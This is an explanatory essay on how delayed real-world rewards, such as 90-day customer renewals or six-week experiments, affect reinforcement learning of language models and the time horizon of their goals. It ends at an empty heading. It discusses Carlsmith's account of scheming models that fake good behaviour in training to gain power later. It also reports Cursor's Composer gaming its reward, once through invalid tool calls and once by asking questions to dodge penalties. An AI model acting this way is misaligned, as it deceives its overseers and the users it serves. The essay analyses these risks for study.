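# Delayed real-world rewards, the length of training episodes and the time horizon of learned goals

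## What an episode, a reward delay and a goal horizon are

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it on large language models to make their answers more agreeable to people and to make them better at programming and mathematics. The score usually comes quickly in these cases, since a program can run the model's code as soon as it is written. Other results take longer. A chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish, and a company that wants its support software to keep customers finds out only months later whether they stayed.

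A delayed real-world reward is a score of this slower kind. Such rewards matter to AI safety because training on distant results might produce a model that cares about distant results, perhaps including some later than any its training measured. Researchers worry that an AI system might behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards. One precondition for that behaviour is a goal that concerns results later than those training measures.

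### Policies, returns and updates

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat observes a state (the temperature) and takes an action (turning the heater on or off). Its policy is a function that gives each state a probability distribution over actions. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. At first the policy is mostly random and the temperature swings wildly, but after many runs the thermostat settles on a sensible policy.

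With a language model, the policy is the model and the state is the text so far. The action can be defined as either the next token (a word or a piece of one) or the whole reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a learned model of people's preferences, developers usually treat the whole reply as the action. An episode is then one prompt and one reply, with a single reward for the whole episode. An agent that calls tools, reads the results and tries again produces a longer trajectory, and its reward may come only at the end.

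The algorithm tries to make the return large, that is, the sum of the rewards that follow an action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Policy-gradient methods turn returns into changes to the model. The algorithm runs the current policy many times and computes the return that followed each action. It then shifts the model's parameters a little, in the direction that makes actions with high returns more probable. In symbols, that direction is

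∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J(θ) is the expected return of a policy with parameters θ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and E is an average over trajectories. The return Gₜ weights the update, so the larger the return that follows an action, the more the update raises that action's probability.

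The formula contains no description of how the environment behaves (how fast the room warms, for example). Its derivation starts from the probability of a whole trajectory, which does include that behaviour, but the environment's behaviour does not depend on θ, so those terms vanish when one takes the gradient. The algorithm needs only a record of what the model did and the return that followed. It requires no information about how the actions led to the return or how long that took, so the mathematics allows a reward that arrives months later.

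In practice, developers subtract a baseline from the return, such as an average of recent returns. Suppose 80% of customers renew whatever the support software tells them. A conversation that precedes a renewal then counts as +0.2, and one that precedes a cancellation counts as −0.8. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the expected update.

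### Discounting, and why steps are not days

According to Murphy, the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when an interaction could go on for ever, and it favours early rewards over late ones. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, a reward 90 steps away keeps about 40% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, and there is no discounting when γ = 1. The factor can also be read as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, which gives a policy with γ = 0.99 a horizon on the order of 100 steps.

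The exponent counts steps, and the developer decides what a step is. In Murphy's example, a step lasts a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. With steps of one day, the same γ would correspond to almost three weeks. The choice of step also determines how much a reward six weeks away is discounted. At γ = 0.99, if a step is a day, the reward is 42 steps away and keeps about 66% of its weight. If a step is an hour, the reward is 1,008 steps away and keeps almost none. If a step is an action by the agent, and the agent does nothing while it waits, the six weeks add no steps and so cause no discounting.

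That last way of counting is the usual one for language models, and their developers mostly don't use a discount. According to Lambert, they set γ = 1 so that the algorithm treats every token as part of the same action. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on using AI feedback in place of human feedback, notes that if only the final reward differs from zero and γ = 1, the return at every step equals that final reward. The reward therefore counts as much for the first word of a reply as for the last, whether it took three seconds or three months to arrive. So we shouldn't expect ordinary discounting to keep a language model short-sighted by default.

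### Two agents and three lengths

A company might use a language model as a support agent. A customer complains about a bill in a conversation that lasts three minutes, and the agent sends six replies. Ninety days later, the company checks whether the customer still subscribes, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if she does and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a laboratory agent spends an afternoon and about 200 tool calls reading earlier results, then proposes an experiment. Technicians set the experiment up, and the results come in after six weeks. The reward is 1 if the experiment worked.

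The "horizon" of such a task can mean different things. It can mean the number of decisions, which for the support agent is six, all made within three minutes. It can mean the reward delay, which is the calendar time between an action and the arrival of the reward that depends on it, here 90 days. It can also mean the span of consequences that can affect the training update. This span is also about 90 days, because anything the conversation sets in motion during that time can change the reward if it affects whether the customer stays. For example, the agent may have offered a discount that expires in the second month, or promised a refund that the billing department never pays. Later events don't affect the update, so a customer who leaves on day 91 yields the same reward as one who stays for ten years.

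The delay and the span can differ. Suppose the company pays graders to score only the transcripts, which sit in a queue for 90 days before anyone reads them. The delay is as long as before, but the customer's later decisions can no longer affect the score, so the span shrinks to roughly the conversation itself. The number of decisions does not determine the delay or the span either. The laboratory agent takes over thirty times as many actions as the support agent but waits less than half as long for its reward.

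### Two meanings of "episode"

In the textbook sense, a task is episodic if the interaction stops at a terminal state and a new episode then begins from a fresh start, as in a game of chess. Murphy contrasts this with a continual task, in which the agent could go on interacting forever. The definition does not specify which state to treat as terminal. For a support agent, it could be, for example, the end of the chat or the check on day 90.

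*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a long report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as one game or one conversation with a user, that developers have chosen to call an episode and at the end of which they give a reward. The incentivized episode depends on what the training process actually does. For a model that acts at time t₁, it is the period after t₁ that training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. The model could ignore any later consequences without direct pressure from training to stop ignoring them.

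Carlsmith illustrates the upper limit with a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July. The incentivized episode can be at most six months long, since no update during the run could have responded to a consequence more than six months after the action. It may well be much shorter. The sensitivity he has in mind is causal: the model acts, the consequences occur, and then an update arrives that reflects them. (Rewards that rest on a forecast of the consequences are a harder case.)

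The two kinds of episode often coincide because developers tend to choose a unit that ends when they give the reward or when the environment resets, or whose events have no obvious way of affecting the next unit. But calling something an episode does not limit what training rewards. Carlsmith stresses this, and worries that casual readers will confuse the two concepts and be reassured without good reason by a short "episode". To tell whether the two match, one has to trace how the gradients flow in the particular training process.

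The support agent's engineers would naturally call the three-minute conversation an episode, but its incentivized episode appears to last 90 days. A commenter on the forum version of Carlsmith's passage suggests a related idea, that an episode covers roughly everything on a causal path from an action to its reward. For the support agent, that would include the chat, the customer's second bill and the company's subscription database.

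Carlsmith measures the incentivized episode in calendar time, but points out that a model might not. In training, the model may instead encounter a limit on tokens, simulated time-steps or keystrokes. Training can pause and restart, and a user can wait a day between two messages without the model receiving any sign of it. Learning to finish an errand within 100 clicks therefore doesn't teach a model anything definite about hours or days.

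### Goals that outlast the episode

The incentivized episode is part of the training process, whereas the goal horizon describes how far into the future the trained model cares about outcomes. Talking about a model's goals assumes, as Carlsmith explicitly does, that we can understand the model as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. Even under that assumption, the goal horizon and the episode can have different lengths.

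Carlsmith's example is a model rewarded in training for collecting as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. It might learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or it might learn to maximize gold coins over all time. On most runs, both goals presumably lead the model to pick up the coins in reach, so the rewards are equal and don't favor the shorter goal. The goals lead to different behavior only when the model can give up coins now for more coins later, for instance by spending its ten minutes digging a mine. A model with the unlimited goal would start digging and score badly, and training would update it against digging. If training rarely offers such a choice, a model with the unlimited goal may score just as well. The goal may also survive with somewhat lower scores, because training leaves some room for less than the best performance, which Carlsmith calls slack. A ten-minute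 reward therefore doesn't guarantee a ten-minute goal, though this doesn't make the unlimited goal likely.

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes that occur after the incentivized episode ends. Whether a goal counts as one depends on the training. Suppose a support agent has the goal of keeping a customer for 60 days. This goal lies within the episode if the agent's reward arrives on day 90 and reflects whether the customer stayed, but it extends beyond the episode if the company scores the agent only on the transcript.

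On Carlsmith's account, a schemer has more than a beyond-episode goal. It also has situational awareness, meaning that it understands that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. And it performs well in training because it has concluded that this will help it, or other AI systems, gain more power later. It wants that power for the sake of its long-term goal.

A reward-seeker also aims at the reward, but for its own sake. Carlsmith compares the reward-seeker to an employee who simply likes getting good performance reviews, and the other kind of model to one who wants them because they lead to a raise and eventually a nicer house. He mainly has in mind reward-seekers that care only about reward on the current episode. A model that wanted as much reward as possible over all time would have a beyond-episode goal, and he would count it as a schemer if that goal led it to play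 along in training so as to gain power later. He thinks people move too quickly from the idea that a model wants reward on the episode to the idea that it wants reward over all time.

Carlsmith gives a subjective probability of about 25% that a model will scheme if it is goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human, and has gone through standard training on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He calls this a gut estimate, and it is better to treat it as one careful person's worry than as a measurement. Delayed rewards are relevant because the estimate assumes training on long-horizon, real-world tasks.

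They raise two questions. The first is whether a reward that comes after 90 days or six weeks stretches the incentivized episode to match, or whether the shortcuts developers take to avoid the wait keep it short. The second is whether a longer episode also lengthens the model's goal horizon, and whether that horizon then extends past the episode's end. The episode's length does not by itself determine the goal horizon. A support agent with a 90-day episode could end up with a goal that has no time limit, or, if pleased customers nearly always renew, it could end up caring only that the customer sounds pleased when the chat closes.

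## How late rewards enter training and what waiting costs

### Why developers want rewards from consequences

A company that doesn't want to wait 90 days to learn whether a customer stayed can pay someone to read the conversation and score it the same afternoon. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, call this "human prejudgement", because the judge scores the action before anyone has seen what it leads to. They object that an agent trained on these scores can't discover strategies that are better than they look to the judges, so the judges' understanding limits the agent's performance.

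Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's effects on the world. A health assistant's reward could come from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor's from exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert's prediction from reading the recipe isn't grounded, because it doesn't measure a consequence of the recipe. By the same standard, the support agent's grounded reward is the customer's decision to renew rather than a grader's opinion of the transcript.

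The essay's other main proposal is to let agents run long enough to receive slow rewards such as exam results and renewals. Language models have mostly worked in short episodes, in which a user asks, the model answers, and little carries over to the next exchange. Silver and Sutton would replace these with a continuing stream of actions and observations. Their proposed health agent would follow a user's sleep and diet for months, and their tutor would adapt to a pupil for months or even years. A step may bring no immediate benefit, or even do short-term harm, and still contribute to later success. For example, a tutor might set exercises that a pupil dislikes and mostly gets wrong, because they will help her remember more by the time of the exam. The tutor could learn to set such exercises if its reward came from the exam, but a reward at the end of the lesson would discourage them.

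Silver and Sutton propose a learned reward function that combines measurements according to the user's goal, in answer to the objection that no single measurement captures what people want. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's later satisfaction could adjust that function. They grant that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents that pursue long-term goals on their own leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. Their essay is a proposal and a forecast, and it doesn't report any agent trained on outcomes months away.

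Often no reward arrives at all. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) lists the lack of reliable reward signals as one reason reinforcement learning remains hard for language agents in the real world, and proposes that agents learn without rewards, from the states their own actions produce. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from users' refinements, describes the same gap in deployed systems, where agents accumulate vast amounts of experience but no program can check whether an action achieved what the task required. The support agent is an exception because a billing database records whether the customer still subscribes.

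### Rewards from users within hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published two accounts of training models on its users' reactions. SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026 and has since brought its coding tools under the name Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

The simpler of the two systems is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that she can accept with one key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

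0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only if p is above 25%. A model that maximizes this reward therefore shows nothing when acceptance is unlikely. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions for the next update. The model that came out of this process made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted the ones it made at a 28% higher rate. So the training improved what it rewarded. A programmer may still delete an accepted suggestion the next morning, and the simplified reward would not register it.

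Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. Users generally respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the reward delay is much shorter than the cycle.

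Cursor trains with real users even though coding is easy to simulate. Jackson and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer much more easily than the person who gives it instructions. A model of the user would introduce errors that training with real users avoids.

Cursor tested the result by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Edit persistence is the most interesting measure here because it depends on what happens after the conversation. But Jackson and colleagues don't specify how long an edit must persist to count, or whether persistence is also part of the reward.

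Cursor also reports that it at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. A 90-day delay makes this kind of flaw more likely, because customers merge accounts or change addresses in the meantime, and some conversations will have no matching outcome on day 90. If the company drops those conversations, training favours any behaviour that makes an unhappy customer harder to match.

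In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. The rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks hard to sustain, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. Their argument is more reassuring when users complain within the hour than when they cancel three months later.

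Training on users' reactions supplements training on constructed tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding problems in environments that imitate real sessions. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Grok 4.5, its joint model with SpaceXAI, was trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including users' interactions with code and tools, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*. A developer can train a model on the text of such records without using the users' reactions as a reward. Cursor describes the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.5 as practice on difficult problems in realistic environments.

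Cursor expects user feedback to arrive more slowly as agents take on longer background tasks, because users may return only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, since users will be judging finished work instead of a single edit, and they are adapting their training cycle to it. But they are planning for delays of hours, and a 90-day renewal or a six-week experiment is a much harder case.

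### Changing the weights or changing the notes

Suppose the laboratory agent's experiment fails. The developers can treat the failure as a reward of 0 and adjust the model's weights. They can also leave the weights alone and record the failure in a file that the agent reads before it proposes its next experiment. People call both learning from experience. Silver and Sutton do so explicitly in a footnote, where they allow an agent to adapt either through its weights or through feedback in its context (the text the model has in front of it). If the developers delete the file and the agent goes back to proposing the failed experiment, the lesson was stored only in the file.

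*Synergy* (2026) describes an agent that stores a compact record of what it did after an interaction and can later retrieve that record into its context. Each record carries several learned values, which estimate how useful it will be when retrieved again. A separate "reward agent" infers from the dialogue how well the interaction went and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. When confidence is low, the values are adjusted only slightly. These adjustments influence what the agent does next, and they can happen without any change to the language model's weights.

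Notes have practical advantages when results are slow. The agent can use a result on the day it arrives, and a note can explain why an experiment failed, whereas a reward is only a number. A note also needs only one result, while Cursor's weight updates need large batches because users' reactions are a noisy signal. A laboratory that completes twenty experiments in six weeks will struggle to fill such a batch. A subscription business with 10,000 support conversations a day would find it easier, since its first 90 days of conversations would provide 900,000 outcomes once they had all come in.

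If a company announces that its agent learns from experiments or from customer retention, it may mean that the results change the model's weights, or only that the agent is given notes about them. The difference matters for the incentivized episode, because a note about last month's failure can improve the agent's next proposal without training the model to care about results six weeks away. Cursor does change its model's weights in response to real users, but its rewards arrive within hours, so its success is weak evidence about whether the same method would work with rewards that take months.

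### How much of the delay a trajectory has to contain

Suppose a company does want to change the weights. Whether the reward arrives after three seconds or 90 days, the support agent's trajectory is three minutes long and its six replies give the policy-gradient formula six terms. The company has to keep the transcript, preferably with the probabilities the model gave to its replies, and match it to the customer's record on day 90.

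The laboratory agent is in the same position, since it makes all its tool calls in one afternoon and has nothing to do while the experiment runs. Its trajectory is longer than the support agent's only because it does more work.

A company could also ask an agent to look after a customer for the whole 90 days, writing to her once a week and reading her answers. The agent makes about 13 decisions during the delay. The seventh message depends on how the customer answered the sixth, so a record of that decision has to include the earlier exchanges. The reward on day 90 reflects all 13 messages together, so the trajectory spans the full three months. Silver and Sutton's health agent and tutor would work like this, since they keep acting while the outcome develops. So would a coding agent that works in the background for five hours before the user looks at the result.

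Such a trajectory can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Cursor handles this in Composer 2 by having the model summarize its work and continue from the summary, several times if the task is hard. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training reinforces summaries that kept what the agent later needed and discourages those that lost it. This lets one reward cover a long series of actions, although a coding task is far shorter than three months of customer care.

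A company that doesn't want to wait can also give a provisional reward and revise it later. Suppose the customer rates the chat 0.9 out of 1 when it closes, and the company trains on that score the same day. On day 90 she cancels, so the reward should have been 0. The company can then apply a correction of −0.9 to the same conversation. If the model hadn't changed since the first update, the two updates would cancel exactly, as if the reward had been 0. But the model has changed, so the correction acts on different weights from those the first update adjusted. The provisional score has also influenced the versions of the model that handled other customers in the meantime. The values in *Synergy* also change after the fact, but they change because the agent uses a record again, not because new information arrives about the original interaction.

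A revised reward doesn't require a longer transcript than an ordinary late reward, because the company only has to find the original conversation and change its score. (Whether the revision extends the incentivized episode is a separate question.) Of these cases, only the one where the agent keeps acting during the 90 days requires a trajectory that covers them. A developer who trains on short trajectories may therefore still be using rewards that arrive months later.

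### Four updates a year

Even when the transcript is short, a late reward can slow training enormously. Composer's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 successive updates a year. If the support agent's company waits 90 days for the results of each update before making the next, it can make only four a year, and would need more than 430 years to make 1,750.

The company could avoid the wait by updating the model every day on that day's results. After the first 90 days, each day would bring the outcomes of conversations held 90 days earlier. But the model that held those conversations would be 90 updates behind the one in training.

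| Training schedule | Updates in a year | Age of the data, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tab, with a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours | about 4,400 to 5,800 | almost none |
| Composer, with a cycle of five hours | about 1,750 | almost none |
| Wait six weeks for each experiment | 8 | none |
| Wait 90 days for each renewal | 4 | none |
| Update daily on 90-day-old renewals | 365 | 90 |
| Update every five hours on 90-day-old renewals | about 1,750 | about 430 |

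The company with four updates a year has hundreds of thousands of conversations to average over, so it can estimate very accurately which direction improves the model. However, the gradient gives the best direction only for the model as it is now. After a large step, the best direction may be different, and no matter how many conversations the company has already averaged over, it needs new ones with the updated model to find out.

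Laboratory work has the same structure. If there is money for a thousand experiments, technicians may be able to run them at the same time, and the agent gets a thousand results after six weeks. It can't use those results to plan a second round until the six weeks are over. Silver and Sutton describe a contrasting case, AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. A program can check a proof without waiting for anything in the physical world.

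In their essay, Silver and Sutton suggest that waiting for real-world results may be a safety benefit because it could act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. A new drug, for example, needs trials that take time even if an AI system designed it. Their suggestion fits the arithmetic for training that has to wait for new physical results at every step, but fits it much less well for mathematics or programming, where answers come quickly. In other fields, developers can shorten the wait if they find an early measurement that predicts the late result. The size of the slowdown also depends on how much a model can learn from old data.

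### Learning from an older model's behaviour

Training data is on-policy if it comes from the same version of the model that the developer is updating, and off-policy if it comes from an older one. The policy-gradient formula assumes on-policy data because it averages over the actions that the current policy takes. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give this as the reason for Tab's fast release cycle. Once they update the model, their existing samples come from the previous version, and they can see what the new version does only by releasing it.

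Suppose the support agent at first offers a discount in 10% of its conversations, and customers who get one renew more often. Daily updates raise the share of conversations with a discount by half a percentage point a day. After 90 updates the share is 55%, but the results that arrive that day come from conversations held when it was 10%, so few of them show what the agent now does most often.

A standard correction reweights the old data. The developer multiplies each conversation's contribution by the ratio

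π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which is the probability that the current model gives to the action divided by the probability that the old model gave to it. Each conversation with a discount then counts 5.5 times (55% divided by 10%), and each conversation without one counts half (45% divided by 90%). The average comes out right, but it now depends heavily on 10 conversations. A common measure of how much such a sample is worth is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives about 31, so the 100 old conversations are worth roughly as much as 31 fresh ones.

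The problem is much worse in real conversations, because they contain many tokens and the ratios for each token multiply. If the current model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole text is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the ratio is about 1 in 28,500. A handful of conversations can therefore outweigh all the rest. Developers often cap the ratios to prevent this, but capping introduces some bias into the average. Ratios also can't help if the current model does something the old one never did, because the old data contains no examples of it.

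Cursor ran into a related problem when it measured how far apart two versions of a model's probabilities were, which it does to penalize large departures. A popular estimate is (r − 1) − log r, where r is a ratio of two probabilities like the one above. Its variance is low when the two distributions are close but becomes extremely large as they move apart. When r is 17,000, this estimate is almost 17,000, while the simpler estimate −log r, which Cursor uses, is about −10.

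The company also works to keep its data fresh. During Composer 2's training, one set of machines generates practice runs while another updates the weights, so a long run can be out of date before it ends. Cursor's main strategy is to keep the samples as close to on-policy as it can by sending new weights to the generating machines quickly, even in the middle of a run, so that at least the later tokens come from a recent version. If staleness within a single run justifies this much engineering, data that is 90 daily updates old should concern a developer much more.

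Reweighting also fails when customers change their behaviour in response to the agent. Suppose that discounts help only while the agent offers them in fewer than 30% of conversations, because beyond that customers learn to complain to get one. If the rate is 10% when the first results arrive, on day 0, and rises by half a point a day, it reaches the best rate of 30% on day 40. But the results arriving that day come from conversations at the old 10% rate, so they still show a benefit from more discounts. Results from conversations at 30% don't arrive until day 130, when the agent is offering discounts in 75% of conversations. The rate then has to come down, and the same delay will take it well below 30% before the results show that it has dropped too far. Reweighting can't prevent this, because the old conversations contain no information about how customers behave when discounts are common.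 Jackson and colleagues warn more generally that off-policy training makes a behaviour more likely to keep increasing after it has stopped helping.

The damage depends more on how much the model has changed since it produced the data than on how many days or updates have passed. If the company made each daily update a tenth as large, the discount rate would rise by only 0.05 points a day, or 4.5 points in 90 days. The old conversations would still resemble the new ones, and the rate would peak at 34.5% instead of 75%. But the agent would need 400 days to get from 10% to 30%, compared with 40 days with the larger updates.

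## Why a delayed outcome is hard to credit to an action

Suppose the support agent refunds a customer who complained about her bill, and 90 days later she still subscribes. She may have stayed because of the refund or because the agent apologized well, or she may never have thought of leaving. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for an outcome. Policy-gradient methods do this crudely by crediting an action with whatever reward comes after it, a rule that *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as "post hoc ergo propter hoc". The rule still works on average because coincidences cancel out over enough conversations, but when the outcome is delayed, the number of conversations needed can be enormous.

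### Noise from the world and noise from the other actions

Over 90 days, a customer may lose her job or a rival may halve its prices, and either event can decide whether she renews. This noise would exist even if the agent had sent only one reply. A separate difficulty is that the company has only one number to divide among the agent's six replies. Even in a perfectly predictable world, a single reward of 1 wouldn't show which reply mattered. For the laboratory agent, about 200 tool calls share one result.

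Both problems affect the variance of the policy-gradient estimate, that is, how much the estimate would change if the company repeated the exercise with other customers. For one conversation with T replies, the estimate is

ĝ = (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where R is the reward on day 90 and b is the baseline. The noise from the world enters through the multiplier R − b. With a baseline of 0.8, the multiplier is +0.2 or −0.8, as before, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and its standard deviation is 0.4. If a better reply raises the chance of renewal by half a percentage point, it shifts the multiplier's average by 0.005, which is one eightieth of that standard deviation.

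The division problem arises because the estimate is a sum with one term per reply, and every term has the same noisy multiplier. If the terms are about equally large and uncorrelated, the estimate's variance grows in proportion to T, the number of replies. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) gives this proportionality but later warns that no factor based on length alone holds in every case, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the terms correlate.

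The other replies also add noise to the reward for any one reply, because a good third reply may be followed by a terrible fourth one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the same action can therefore earn different rewards on different attempts, and that the variance in reward can grow exponentially with the number of turns.

The effect of a longer wait depends on the reward. If the reward is a running total, such as the customer's payments, each extra month adds noise. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) analyses a simplified case in which the steps don't affect one another. In that case, a longer horizon only adds noise to the estimate of how good an action was. If the reward is a yes or no with an 80% average, its variance is 0.16 however long the company waits. But a longer wait gives other events more time to influence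 the outcome, so the conversation's own effect will often shrink.

### How many customers it takes

A common rule of thumb gives the number of customers a company needs in each of two groups to detect a difference between them:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the usual renewal rate and δ is the difference to detect. By convention, the company accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of seeing one that does. The true difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and the 16 is roughly 2 × 2.8². The rule assumes that the groups are equally large and that customers don't affect one another.

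If retention is 80% and an action adds half a percentage point, n is 16 × 0.16 / 0.005², or about 102,000 customers in each group. At 10,000 conversations a day, the company would collect both groups in about 20 days and then have to wait 90 more.

Suppose the half point comes from 50 decisions that contribute equally, so that each adds 0.01 points. Detecting an effect 50 times smaller takes 2,500 times as many customers, or about 256 million in each group. The company can vary all 50 decisions at random in the same conversations, so it doesn't need new customers for each decision, but filling the two groups would still take 140 years.

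Assuming that every decision contributes equally is pessimistic. Zhang suggests that in agents' tasks a few decisions often matter far more than the rest. If one of the 50 decisions accounts for the whole half point, about 220,000 customers per group would be enough to detect its effect, even if the company doesn't know which decision it is and has to test all 50 against a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. An action that adds five points needs only about 1,000 customers per group.

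Training doesn't have to pass a significance test. An update can be mostly noise and still help, provided that many updates add up in the right direction. The calculation shows roughly how much data the company needs before it can rely on that direction for a particular decision. (Whether so weak a signal could shape a model's goals is a separate question.)

Noise from the world may be less of a problem for the laboratory agent, since a good proposal can greatly improve an experiment's chance of success. If one kind of proposal succeeds 50% of the time and another 30%, the rule requires about 96 experiments of each kind. But a laboratory that completes twenty experiments every six weeks would need more than a year to run both sets.

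### What advertisers found

Advertisers have a similar problem. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on the campaigns. The experiments randomly assigned people to a group that could see the advertisements or to a control group, and recorded each person's purchases or, for the financial firms, new accounts. The median campaign lasted 14 days and reached more than a million people. Every experiment had hundreds of thousands of people in both groups.

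In a typical retail campaign, advertising cost 14 cents per person and had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75. By the rule above, detecting a 35-cent increase takes about 735,000 people in each group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss the effect 74% of the time.

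The median confidence interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. The median experiment for financial firms, whose customers either open an account or don't, would have had to be 1,241 times larger. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks.

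The retention example is less extreme, with a half-point effect of 0.0125 standard deviations compared with 0.0047 for the typical retail campaign. A conversation about a wrong bill probably also influences a customer more than a banner advertisement does. So the advertising study doesn't prove that a support agent's effect on retention is equally hard to detect. But it does show that firms with random assignment, purchase records for each person and huge samples could remain unsure whether their spending had paid off, even when most of them waited only weeks for the result.

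### Errors that more data does not remove

The comparison so far has been noisy but fair. If it is biased, a larger sample only makes the company more confident in a wrong answer.

Confounding is the best-known case. Suppose a company has 4,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are angry. Without a discount, 50% of the angry customers and 90% of the calm ones would renew, and a discount raises the renewal rate by five percentage points in both groups. Human staff offer a discount to 90% of the angry customers and 10% of the calm ones. Of the 1,200 customers who get a discount, 780 (65%) renew, compared with 2,480 (89%) of the 2,800 who don't. The company's records therefore make a helpful discount appear to lower the renewal rate by 24 points.

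A policy-gradient method that trains on the model's own conversations mostly avoids this confounding. The model chooses its replies partly at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it has seen, so among equally angry customers it offers a discount to some and not to others, as in a small randomized experiment. This protection fails if the company trains on records of human staff without adjustment, or if a supervisor who can see more than the model does influences some of its choices.

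When the true effect is small, even slight confounding can hide it. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 when it leads to a purchase, so it must persuade one person in 6,000 to break even. If the people who see it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference is 600 times as large as the break-even effect.

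Treating one customer differently can also affect others. Suppose the agent can move people to the front of the queue for a human specialist, and does so for half the customers. Those who move up renew 81% of the time, and the others, who now wait longer, renew 79% of the time. The comparison shows a gain of two points, but overall retention is still 80%. An agent trained on these rewards would learn to move up as many people as possible, even though this doesn't raise overall retention. The company could randomize whole regions instead of single customers, so that people who share a queue get the same treatment, but it would then have only a few dozen regions to compare instead of hundreds of thousands of independent customers.

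A third error arises when some outcomes are still unknown. Suppose a laboratory's quick experiments succeed 30% of the time and its slow ones 50%, but only two in five of the slow successes have appeared by week six. If the laboratory then scores every unfinished experiment as a failure, slow experiments appear to succeed 20% of the time, and training steers the agent towards quick ones. Leaving out the unfinished experiments doesn't correct this if all the slow failures are known by week six, because the slow experiments with results then have a success rate of 29%, still below that of the quick ones. The laboratory can avoid the error by waiting until every experiment has had time to finish, but that lengthens the delay.

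### Baselines and critics

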